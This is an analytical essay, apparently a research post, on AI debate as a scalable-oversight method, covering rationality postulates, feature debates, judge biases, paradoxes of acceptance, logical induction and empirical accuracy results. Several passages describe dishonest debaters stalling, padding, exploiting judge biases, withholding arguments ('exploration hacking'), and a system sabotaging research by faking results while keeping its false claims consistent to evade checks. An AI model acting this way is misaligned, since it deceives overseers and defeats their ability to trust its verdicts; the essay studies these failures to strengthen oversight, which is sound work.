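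Lean also can't establish premises about the world. It can verify that "Tom's car is in the car park" follows from "Tom is at the office" and "Tom always parks in the car park when he is at the office", but someone still has to judge whether he is at the office. If an argument rests on 64 such premises, a formal proof rules out errors in the deduction but leaves the sensitivity to the premises at 64. Proofs in Lean therefore restore closure within mathematics, but not for conclusions that combine many uncertain facts.

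Proof assistants could help more with consistency. If Bob suspects that the claims in a verdict set cannot all be true, he could submit a Lean proof that they lead to a contradiction. A computer could check this falsum argument even if it needed more nested case splits than any person could follow. Bob would first have to translate the claims into formal language, and the judge would have to confirm that "at the office" means the same thing in each of them.

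## Irrelevant material in debates

A proof in Lean can expose a contradiction among verdicts, but an undetected contradiction could let a debater prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a laboratory lets debaters cite earlier verdicts as premises, and those verdicts include both p and ¬p, where p is a claim about coffee. A debater could then use them in a valid proof of any claim about the weather, which non-interference is meant to prevent.

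### Non-interference for a debate

Nobody seems to have stated non-interference for AI debate, but the general definition can be applied to it. Let B₁ be the material debaters can use to argue about a claim x, and let B₂ be material that shares no vocabulary with x or B₁. Non-interference requires that x win with B₁ and B₂ together exactly when it wins with B₁ alone. If the judge's decisions vary, adding B₂ should not change x's probability of winning.

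Statements that appear to share no vocabulary can still be relevant to each other. D'Agostino and Modgil count the declared opposites of a statement as part of its vocabulary, so that "bachelor" is not treated as irrelevant to "married". Ordinary language has many more connections that don't show in the words. "The building closed at noon" has almost no words in common with "Tom is at his desk", but is clearly relevant to it. A laboratory would have to include the background knowledge that links such statements before calling anything irrelevant.

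Borg and Straßer (2018), in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, call non-interference a syntactic kind of relevance because it depends on which symbols appear. They contrast it with a semantic kind, under which adding something that already follows from the premises should not change the conclusions. In a debate, repeating an established point would then make no difference.

Irrelevant material can change a debate's verdict in three ways:

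- Explosion: a debater derives an arbitrary conclusion from an unrelated contradiction.
- False strength: irrelevant additions make an argument seem stronger than it is.
- Lost time: irrelevant statements use up a debate of limited length.

D'Agostino and Modgil's formal theory covers explosion and false strength, but it assumes away lost time.

### Feature debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates of limited length using a simple model called a feature debate. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those features.

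Both debaters know all the features. They name their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They cannot repeat a feature, and the model excludes lies because the judge could check and punish them. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and calculates the expected answer from the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

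If the true answer depends on N features or fewer, optimal play always leads to it, because either debater can reveal all those features whatever the other does. But one more relevant feature can make the error as large as possible.

Suppose a building is safe only if all four of its fire doors close, and they all do. Alice argues that it is safe and Bob argues that it is not. Each can make three statements. Alice reveals that three of the doors close, while Bob reveals the colours of three walls. If the judge initially gave each door a 50% chance of closing, the final estimate is a 50% chance that the building is safe. If the judge initially gave each door a 10% chance, the final estimate is 10%. In Kovařík and Carey's worst case, it is zero.

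Kovařík and Carey's rules clearly violate non-interference, a postulate they do not discuss. If the four doors were the building's only features, the debaters would reveal them all in four statements, and the judge would know that the building was safe. The walls give Bob something else to talk about, which changes the verdict even though every statement is true and the judge calculates correctly.

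The judge in the model treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them strategically, so it cannot ask why Bob never mentioned the fourth door, as a human judge might.

### Stalling and confusing the judge

Bob can also make Alice use up her statements. Suppose the building's alarm is switched off for repairs, but a temporary alarm keeps the building safe. Both facts are equally unlikely beforehand. When Bob reveals the repairs, the judge's estimate of the probability that the building is safe drops almost to zero, and Alice has to use one of her statements on the temporary alarm just to restore it.

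Kovařík and Carey call this stalling. A problem may also take several facts to explain away. If Bob raises ten problems and each takes three facts to answer, Alice needs thirty statements to reply.

A protocol could satisfy non-interference and still let a dishonest debater stall until time runs out, because stalling can use relevant material. The repairs, for example, are relevant to whether the building is safe. The repairs and the temporary alarm would each change the answer alone, although together they do not.

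Some questions confuse the judge until the end of the debate. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of doors are broken. If each door is equally likely to be broken or working, the judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every door. Suppose instead that doors rarely break but all the doors in this building are broken. The judge assumes that the unrevealed doors work. Each new report therefore flips the judge's confident answer, and in a building with many doors, the judge ends up siding with whoever spoke last.

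This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. In a feature debate, the largest possible error is at least half the gap between the judge's final estimates under the two speaking orders, so if changing the order makes a big difference, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. A small difference doesn't show that the debate is a good guide, because both orders can give the same wrong estimate, as they do in the fire door example.

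### When short debates work

Short debates do better when each piece of evidence bears on the question independently, as answers from separate survey respondents might. The judge can then express belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", and add the strength of each piece of evidence to the initial log-odds. The strength is positive if the evidence supports "yes", negative if it supports "no" and zero if it is irrelevant.

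Each debater's best strategy is to reveal their strongest evidence, and the speaking order makes no difference. Any error comes from evidence that the debaters had no time to reveal, and Kovařík and Carey show how to limit this error. Suppose there are thirty pieces of evidence, each debater reveals ten, starting with the strongest, and neither debater's tenth piece shifts the log-odds by more than 0.1. The remaining ten can shift the log-odds by at most 1 in total, which multiplies or divides the odds by at most about 2.7. The judge can also stop the debate once the losing side's remaining evidence is too weak to change the result.

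Irrelevant material has no effect in this model while both debaters have favourable evidence left. If Bob runs out, the rules force him to reveal evidence against himself unless he has something irrelevant to say. Letting debaters stay silent would restore non-interference, but non-interference alone does not make a verdict accurate. In the fire door example, silence would restore it only because Bob could then hide the fourth door in either building.

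Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge who can take in only a little information at a time. Each statement reveals one binary digit of one feature, and the features matter less and less: the first can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. An honest debater who reveals the most important digits first needs 1 + 2 + … + n statements to bring the judge's estimate within L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the truth. If L is 1, fifteen statements bring it within 0.11 and fifty-five within 0.006. (The theorem states a simpler bound, L divided by 2 to the power of √N rounded down, but a slip in the algebra makes it too optimistic for short debates.)

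This guarantee holds even if the opponent talks only about irrelevant features, so it gives an approximate form of non-interference. If the estimates with and without the irrelevant material are both within 0.006 of the truth, they differ by at most 0.012.

### How human and AI judges respond

Real judges don't calculate expected values. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge debates about detective stories, in which one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one of 68 debates based on four stories. In 64 of the debates, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a bias concerning long-windedness, jargon, fallacies or early impressions.

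Rewriting a side's speeches shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness, but none was statistically significant by itself.

These results mostly concern style and persuasion. The long-winded speeches come closest to testing non-interference, but they included an extra supporting reason, so the added material was not irrelevant. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none the other way, so the average effect of such rewriting may be smaller than reported. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the rewritten ones.

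Judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the debater accusing the actual culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. This difference is a bad sign by Kovařík and Carey's test. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which that debater spoke first may have been easier.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied social pressure among AI agents in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*. In 100 cases, agents discussed a question using a mix of safe and hazardous sources, and another model gave the final answer. Each case had seven versions, which shared the same question and sources but differed in how many agents argued for the hazardous advice, whether an agent had a senior job title, and how confident the agents sounded. The four models tested, including GPT-4o, were all well behind the best models of late 2026. They reliably rejected the hazardous advice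 when working alone, but social pressure raised their rate of adopting it from 0% to as much as 100%.

This is closer to non-interference, because the judge learns nothing about the question from an invented job title. Mao and colleagues want the final answer to be statistically independent of such cues once the question and sources are fixed. But the agents were not playing a zero-sum game, and the study doesn't show the effect of irrelevant sources, because every case included at least one and kept it the same in all seven versions.

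More direct tests use a single AI judge and no debate. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that when judges checked requests for safety, adding completely irrelevant information to the requests barely changed most judges' overall performance. That is encouraging, although changes to individual verdicts could have cancelled out. Images seem to cause more trouble. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), vision-language models judged text less consistently when it came with an irrelevant image, even though their guidelines said to disregard the image.

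Padding affects some models more than others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions lengthened by filler. Three models preferred the longer versions, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, the models chose it 88% to 100% of the time. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested on-topic but redundant padding along with other biases, and found that judges were more robust when they reasoned step by step before deciding.

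These padding tests concern false strength and do not test non-interference, because the added text shares vocabulary with the answer. A test of non-interference would run the same debates with and without unrelated true material, let the opponent respond, and count how many individual verdicts changed.

### Relevance rules

Some debate rules encourage padding. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters argue for three rounds under a word limit and may not concede, so a debater who runs out of useful arguments must still respond. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treats unanswered arguments as conceded, which rewards a debater for making more arguments than the opponent has room to answer.

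Argumentation theorists have long had rules for keeping a dialogue on topic. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, requires every move after the first to attack or concede an earlier move by the other side. Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007), in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*, define three kinds of relevance:

- R1: the move changes whether the first argument is accepted.
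- R2: a chain of attacks connects the move to the first argument.
- R3: a chain of attacks connects the move to the latest argument.

If players also avoid arguments that earlier moves have refuted, any move that satisfies R1 or R3 also satisfies R2. Neither R1 nor R3 implies the other. Castagna's argument games, in which every move must change who is ahead, use a rule much like R1.

Any of these rules would stop Bob from talking about the walls. But if he could say nothing instead, Alice would still have only three statements for four doors. The rules would also have to give Alice any turn that Bob cannot use for a relevant move, so that she could show that every door closes.

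None of the rules would prevent stalling. When Bob mentions the alarm repairs, he attacks Alice's claim and changes who is ahead, so his move satisfies even R1. R1 can also exclude useful evidence. If a new fact would raise the judge's confidence in Alice's claim from 60% to 70%, R1 forbids her to mention it because it doesn't change who is ahead.

A formal system can check which arguments attack which, but in ordinary language someone has to judge what is relevant. Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can block exact repetition, but a human has to recognise a rephrased point. They also consider a second debate about whether someone is arguing fairly, but warn that it could be harder to judge than the original question. Making the moves explicit can reduce the judge's work. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) adapts a later protocol of Prakken's for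 language models, which have to mark when they are making, conceding or retracting a claim.

Prakken expects the best rules to depend on the time available. Strict turn-taking saves resources when time is short, while looser rules let the parties explore alternatives and return to earlier choices.

### Length limits and the opponent's reply

A length limit stops one debater from overwhelming the judge with text, but it does not make the text relevant. Human policy debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit more arguments into their time limits, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*.

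Tight limits can also make honest arguments less clear. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics in which dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand and stalled. The researchers responded by making each round focus on one disputed claim and limiting arguments to 250 characters. Debaters then struggled to explain unfamiliar concepts precisely, and the dishonest ones exploited the ambiguity.

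Deducting points for length would discourage padding, but irrelevant material would still affect the verdict by counting against whoever introduced it. A standard deduction would also be wrong for some AI judges, since it might offset one model's preference for long answers but exaggerate another's preference for short ones.

Letting the opponent expose contradictions works well against explosion, where a debater uses a contradiction to prove an unrelated claim. If Alice does this with two contradictory verdicts, Bob can answer with a falsum argument, which shows that the verdicts contradict each other. Cross-examination helps against evasion without using up the judge's time, because it takes place outside the main debate. Neither method helps against a debater who makes true, consistent but irrelevant statements.

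In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained to argue without an opponent learned to comment on the judge's opinion instead of sticking to the problem. More time for replies can help if the judge is weak. In the same paper, when the judge was weaker but the first debater could answer the opponent's criticism, accuracy was almost as high as with the stronger judge and no answer. Human judges can also end a debate too soon, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) identifies as a central cause of its judges' mistakes.

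In Mao and colleagues' remedy, the judge forms a view from the sources before reading the discussion. It then reads a transcript without names, titles or expressions of certainty, and may change its view only if the discussion reveals new evidence. This cut the adoption of hazardous advice to 2% or less in every setting. The first view would be less reliable in AI debate, which is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer from the sources alone. Debate transcripts could still omit titles and expressions of certainty.

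The block-sensitivity protocol of Li and colleagues avoids much of the problem. Bob only picks sub-claims and makes no speeches, so he cannot stall. If Alice adds a sub-claim that cannot affect the main claim, its optimal weight is zero and Bob never picks it, so her padding doesn't change the sensitivity of her argument or Bob's chance of finding an error. But Bob has to recognise that the sub-claim is irrelevant, and the judge still has to answer the final question without being swayed by Alice's wording.

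## Whether limited reasoners should meet the postulates

A debate protocol that accepts 64 claims and rejects their conjunction violates closure, but doing so may be reasonable. Since about 1960, philosophers have discussed cases in which a sensible person seems to accept claims that cannot all be true and to refuse to accept some of their consequences. The people in these cases have overlooked nothing, so more computing power would not help them. If they are reasonable, closure and consistency are too strict for anyone with uncertain evidence.

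### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1959. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and three principles:

- Threshold: it is reasonable to accept any claim whose probability is above 0.99.
- Conjunction: if it is reasonable to accept each of two claims, it is reasonable to accept both together as one claim.
- Consistency: it is never reasonable to accept claims that we know cannot all be true.

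The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so by the first principle we may accept that it will lose. The same goes for each of the other 999 tickets. Using the second principle 999 times, we may accept that every ticket will lose. But we also accept that one ticket will win, because the rules of the lottery guarantee it, and accepting both claims violates the third principle.

The conjunctions fail the standard long before the contradiction appears. The probability that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1000, which is 0.991 for nine tickets and exactly 0.99 for ten, so the conjunction fails at the tenth ticket even though each part easily meets the standard.

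The preface paradox comes from *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965). An author believes every statement in her new book. Because readers found mistakes in her earlier books, she also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Makinson's real-life example was a mathematics textbook whose preface mentioned "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

Makinson used no numbers, but suppose the book makes 5,000 statements, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is then about 0.7%. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.99, the author can accept each statement and also accept that the book contains an error. A laboratory with 5,000 debate verdicts and a known error rate of one in a thousand is in much the same position.

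### Which principle to give up

John Pollock rejected the threshold. He held that what we accept should always be closed under deduction, and that it is not reasonable to accept that any given ticket will lose. Standard ASPIC+ matches his view if the claims that individual tickets will lose are equally strong premises. It then produces 1,000 preferred extensions, each with a different winning ticket, and a grounded extension that contains none of these claims.

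Kyburg objected that such a strict standard would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Pollock allowed that we can accept the weaker claim that ticket 1 will very probably lose. But Prakken points out in *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference* that many ordinary default rules also rest on probabilities, so it is unclear why we should add "very probably" here and not everywhere else.

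Kyburg gives up the conjunction principle. He accepts of each of the 1,000 lottery tickets that it will lose, and he also accepts that one of them will win. No two of these claims contradict each other, so they satisfy direct consistency, but they violate closure and indirect consistency. Prakken thinks that giving up the principle entirely goes too far, because people combine their beliefs all the time and it is not always irrational to do so.

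Makinson questioned the consistency requirement. In 1965 he tentatively held that each of the author's beliefs in the preface paradox is rational but the whole set is not, so she would have to change some of them to have a rational set. He called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) goes further and offers criteria for when to leave an inconsistent set alone. He also regarded his lesson and Kyburg's as complementary, and each does depend on the other. Someone who tolerated inconsistency but kept the conjunction principle would accept both that no ticket will win and that one will.

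### A version of ASPIC+ with less closure

Prakken looks for a middle way, in which a deduction from several uncertain claims may be acceptable but need not be. Each claim has its own risk of error, and a deduction that combines them is exposed to all of those risks. An objection can therefore be strong enough to defeat the combination but too weak to defeat any single claim. He makes two changes to ASPIC+ to allow this.

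First, he drops the condition that no group of arguments can be ranked so that each member is stronger than all the others combined. The lottery arguments form such a group. For example, "Ticket 1 will lose" has to be stronger than the argument that the other 999 tickets will lose and so ticket 1 will win.

Second, he allows what he calls semi-restricted rebuttal, in which an argument can attack the conclusion of a strict step if the step combines at least two fallible arguments. Without it, nothing would defeat the argument that ticket 1 will win, and the system would accept that the ticket will both win and lose. Arguments still cannot attack the conclusion of a strict step that uses only one fallible argument, because otherwise a preferred extension could again include the conclusions that John is married and that he is a bachelor.

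Prakken proves that every complete extension is still directly consistent, but closure and indirect consistency now hold only for sets of accepted arguments with at most one fallible member. This is a large concession, because most deductions in a debate combine uncertain claims. For example, the system may accept two uncertain claims, that Tom is at the office and that his car is in the car park whenever he is at the office, without accepting that his car is in the car park. It will accept that conclusion too if no strong enough objection turns up.

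The ranking of arguments now determines which deductions are accepted. In Prakken's example, a lottery has a million tickets, and one argument is weaker than another if its uncertain premises outnumber the other's by more than 600,000. The argument for the claim that k particular tickets will all lose uses k such premises, and the argument against it uses the other 1,000,000 − k. The claim therefore belongs to every preferred extension if k is below 200,000, to only some if k is from 200,000 to 800,000, and to none if k is above 800,000.

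But a conjunction of almost 200,000 tickets has only an 80% chance of being true. To match a threshold of 0.99, the margin would have to be 980,000. Counting premises works only because every ticket has the same chance. Prakken's definitions also don't confine the tolerance to large sets. If the ranking prefers the argument with fewer premises, the system accepts all three incompatible car park premises, because each attack on one of them needs the other two. Prakken leaves open how to define rankings in a principled way.

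### The case for the postulates

The classic objection to tolerating inconsistency is the danger of explosion, where inconsistent beliefs let a reasoner infer anything. Grooters and Prakken, in *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, block explosion by forbidding a reasoner to apply one strict rule to the result of another. Makinson replies to the objection that the danger depends on how freely we combine beliefs. We could infer anything if we used all of classical logic with enough of our beliefs as premises, but never combining beliefs would make us safe only by losing many useful conclusions.

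He proposes to treat conjunction as a "lossy" rule, like a method of compressing images that blurs them slightly each time. Let the improbability of a claim be 1 minus its probability. Then

improbability of (x and y) ≤ improbability of x + improbability of y.

For 64 claims, each with a probability of 99%, the improbabilities add up to at most 0.64, so the conjunction is at least 36% likely. (If the claims are independent, it is about 53% likely.)

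This bound also shows when an inconsistent set can lead a reasoner to a contradiction. Claims that cannot all be true have a conjunction with an improbability of 1, so their separate improbabilities must add up to at least 1. A reasoner who keeps a running total of these improbabilities, and stops before it reaches 1, will never combine enough claims to derive a contradiction. In the lottery, the total reaches 1 only with the last ticket. The car park example has only three premises, so at least one of them can be no more than two-thirds likely.

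Makinson's criteria fit this arithmetic. He would tolerate a known inconsistency if even the smallest inconsistent part of the set is large and removing the conflict would have serious drawbacks. The author could delete the preface, which would be overconfident, or delete statements until an error became unlikely, which would leave a very slim book. Makinson advises her to keep rechecking the text as long as the effort is bearable. The lottery also passes the size test, since it takes all 1,001 claims to produce a contradiction. These three verdicts would fail it: that a subsidy raised wages, that it raised employment, and that it did not raise both. A laboratory should treat them as a sign that something is wrong.

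This assumes that someone adds up the risk of error across verdicts. If a protocol reports only wins and losses, its users have nothing to add up, and they will combine verdicts whether or not the protocol justifies doing so. An engineer who reads 64 verdicts, each saying that a different component will not fail, is likely to conclude that the machine will not fail, even if the documentation warns against that inference. Probably the best practical argument for closure is that people will reason as if it held. Most argumentation theorists still require it. Cramer and Friese define indirect consistency as closure plus direct consistency, so a system like Prakken's, which fails closure, also fails indirect consistency.

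### Probabilities in place of verdicts

A debate protocol could instead return a probability for each claim, as the estimator in prover-estimator debate does for sub-claims. The natural requirement is then probabilistic coherence, which means that logical truths get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and a claim is at least as probable as any claim that implies it. If two claims exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

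Coherence removes the lottery paradox, because we can give each of 1,000 tickets a 0.999 probability of losing and give "every ticket will lose" a probability of 0. It still rules out a protocol that gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its negation. Anyone who treated those figures as fair prices for $1 bets would pay $1.30 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1.

However, coherent probabilities for individual claims may reveal little about the probability that all of them are true. If each of 64 claims has a probability of 99%, their conjunction can have any probability from 36% to 99%, depending on how often the errors occur together. Someone deciding whether to release software needs the probability of the conjunction, so the laboratory has to ask for that as well. The person deciding still needs a cut-off, but can base it on how harmful a failure would be and apply it only to the conjunction.

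Full coherence is also beyond any limited reasoner. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent reasoner must give this claim probability 1 if it is true, because it then follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, as 1 + 1 = 2 does, and probability 0 if it is false. The sensible probability for someone who has not done the calculation is about 10%, which coherence forbids. Even in propositional logic, a coherent reasoner has to recognise every logical truth, which no known method can always do quickly.

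### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with a standard that a computer program can meet. They imagine a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and treat the price on day n as the reasoner's probability on that day. A slow process publishes proved statements. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

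Traders buy and sell at the market's prices, using strategies whose trades for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These possible gains and losses are calculated by valuing its shares under every assignment of truth values that fits what the process has published so far. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and would gain 50 cents a day once the proof was published. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

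Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such a market. Each day, the program combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. They also prove that the prices of any logical inductor become fully coherent in the limit.

Prices can reflect some patterns long before the individual claims are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far too long to run. On day n, the market prices three claims, one for each possible output on input n. As n grows, the sum of these prices approaches 1, even though nobody can yet tell which claim is true. If the sum kept rising above 1.05, a trader could sell one share of each claim, eventually pay out $1 on the true one, and keep at least 5 cents each time. The same reasoning covers other linear inequalities that always hold between the truth values of statements,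 provided a program can list them efficiently. Makinson's bound for a conjunction with a fixed number of parts is one of these, so a logical inductor's prices also satisfy it in the limit.

None of this limits how incoherent the prices can be on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, for any margin of error, the prices eventually stay within it. This can take arbitrarily long. They also prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets the standard. A logical inductor could therefore give 100% to both a claim and its negation every day for a million years.

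We also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement and every margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. For any given statement, we could then search for a proof while also checking for a price that was still too low after the computed day. One of these searches would always succeed, so we could decide whether the statement was provable, but no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

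A debate has a fixed budget and ends after a few rounds, so a guarantee that holds only in the limit does not apply to its verdict. A laboratory could still use traders by giving a program an hour to search for bets on the posted probabilities that make money whatever the truth is. Such a bet would prove that the probabilities are incoherent, but the program's failure to find one in an hour would not prove that they are coherent. Similarly, finding no contradiction at depth 0 does not prove that a set of premises is consistent.

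Logical induction also needs a consistent source of proved statements. In a debate, that source would have to be the human judge's answers, which may conflict. Once they contradict one another, no assignment of truth values fits them all, so no trader's gains can count as growing and any prices meet the standard.

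## What the postulates add to trust in a verdict

A protocol that met every postulate could still give false verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts that Tom is at the office and that his car is in the car park whenever he is there. The verdict set contains both claims and the conclusion that his car is in the car park. The set is closed and consistent, and unrelated information, such as news of rain in Lima, doesn't change it. But if Tom is at home and his car is outside his house, the premise that he is at the office is false, and so is the conclusion about his car, which closure required the set to include.

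*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) imposes logical constraints on language models' answers to multi-part questions. The constraints make the answers more consistent, but the paper similarly warns that they do not guarantee that the individual judgments are correct.

### What a violation shows

We learn more from a violation. When the winning claims cannot all be true, as in the three debates about Tom's car, we know that at least one verdict is wrong even if we don't know where Tom is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems this way when people cannot judge the answers themselves. They found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

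The rate of contradictions also sets a lower bound on the error rate. If a claim and its negation both win in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of all verdicts are wrong. It sets no upper bound, because a judge with a firm false belief may give the same wrong answer in every debate.

This makes it hard to know how much evidence a passed consistency check provides. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) counts a passed check as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, if a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and an organiser checks one at random, the organiser has at least a 1 in 50 chance of catching a faulty schedule. A consistency check on debate verdicts has no known minimum chance of exposing an error, because that chance depends on how the judge's errors are related.

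A violation does not always prove that a verdict is wrong. If a loss only means "undecided", a closure failure may be reasonable caution, as in the lottery example. A contradiction may also come from the judge's own standard, as in the wage subsidy example.

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports a small study of maths problems in which one round of debate among a panel of AI judges raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 73.8% to 97.2%. Out of 141 verdicts, the number that were unanimous but wrong rose from one to seven. A laboratory that wants to learn from its judges' disagreements should therefore record their verdicts before they confer. It should also be wary of rewarding consistency in training, since a system can earn that reward by repeating its mistakes.

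### The safety case

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute shows what a laboratory might want debate verdicts for. It concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a company. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours on a task that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger considered is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't has four steps:

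1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in deployment, because developers keep training the system through debates about its current work.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster, because effective sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows.

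The postulates help little with the first step. Buhl and colleagues worry most about "exploration hacking", in which debaters avoid trying a rewarding move, such as a good counterargument they don't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces it. D'Agostino and Modgil's postulates can hold however few arguments a reasoner has built, so checking verdicts against them would not reveal that debaters had deliberately left arguments out.

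Violations of consistency would most weaken the second step. If a developer claims an error rate of 1%, and a claim and its negation both win in 4% of pairs, then at least 2% of those verdicts are wrong and the developer's figure is too low for those questions. This evidence is valuable because Buhl and colleagues have few other ways to test the step. They suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but accept that the results may not carry over to other fields. Elsewhere they suggest looking for known biases, which they accept would miss unknown ones. However, the cause of a contradiction would still be unclear. The debaters might have missed a flaw, the judge might hold conflicting views, or someone might have changed a word's meaning halfway through.

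Contamination would weaken the second and third steps. If irrelevant padding sways the judge, the best players will learn to pad, and playing well will no longer imply honesty. Deployment may also bring long, cluttered tasks unlike those in training, so an error rate measured on tidy questions could understate the true rate until further training covers such tasks.

Closure matters most in the fourth step. Before using a paper, developers would train a checking version of the system and hold several debates on questions such as whether the paper contains any untrue claims. They would use the paper only if it passed every debate. But "this paper contains no untrue claims" is a conjunction of many claims, so a sound paper may fail, which wastes work but is safe. The danger is that impatient developers might instead debate the claims one by one and then trust the whole paper, ignoring the combined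 risk of error.

Repeating a debate catches errors that vary from one run to the next, but not those of a consistently mistaken judge. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the system coordinates its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible. If it takes 2,000 actions in a run and at most 0.5% are bad, the run is safe only if sabotage requires more than about ten bad actions. Consistency tests are weakest against such a system because a competent saboteur would keep its false claims consistent with one another.

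Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument. The missing evidence includes a good measure of how accurate debate is in practice.

### How accurate debate has been

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The gains shrank when everyone saw the same material, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Newer experiments mostly pair strong debaters with a weaker judge, although newer models have since overtaken all the models they used.

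Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measured how much a protocol favours an AI system that argues for the right answer. They used 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 as debaters. They ran each problem twice, and the system defended the right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the other. Their score is twice the difference between the probabilities that the judge gave to the defended answer in the two runs. The difference was 62 percentage points (a score of 1.24) when the judge ignored the system, 68 to 71 points with debate, and 14 to 18 points with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI adviser. Lengthening the debates did not change the result significantly.

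Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They compared this with consultancy, using a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Debate improved the score by 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating and Gemini 3 Flash judging, by 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and by 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt, with two Qwen models. The other two pairs showed no significant gain. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals had no measurable effect.

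*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two AI consultants look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. The questions came from three sets of expert-level problems, GPQA, SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which exactly one consultant began with the right answer. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the judges' accuracy, averaged over both pairs and both judges.

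| Questions | Judge alone | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% |
| Average | 20% | 57% | 49% | 62% |

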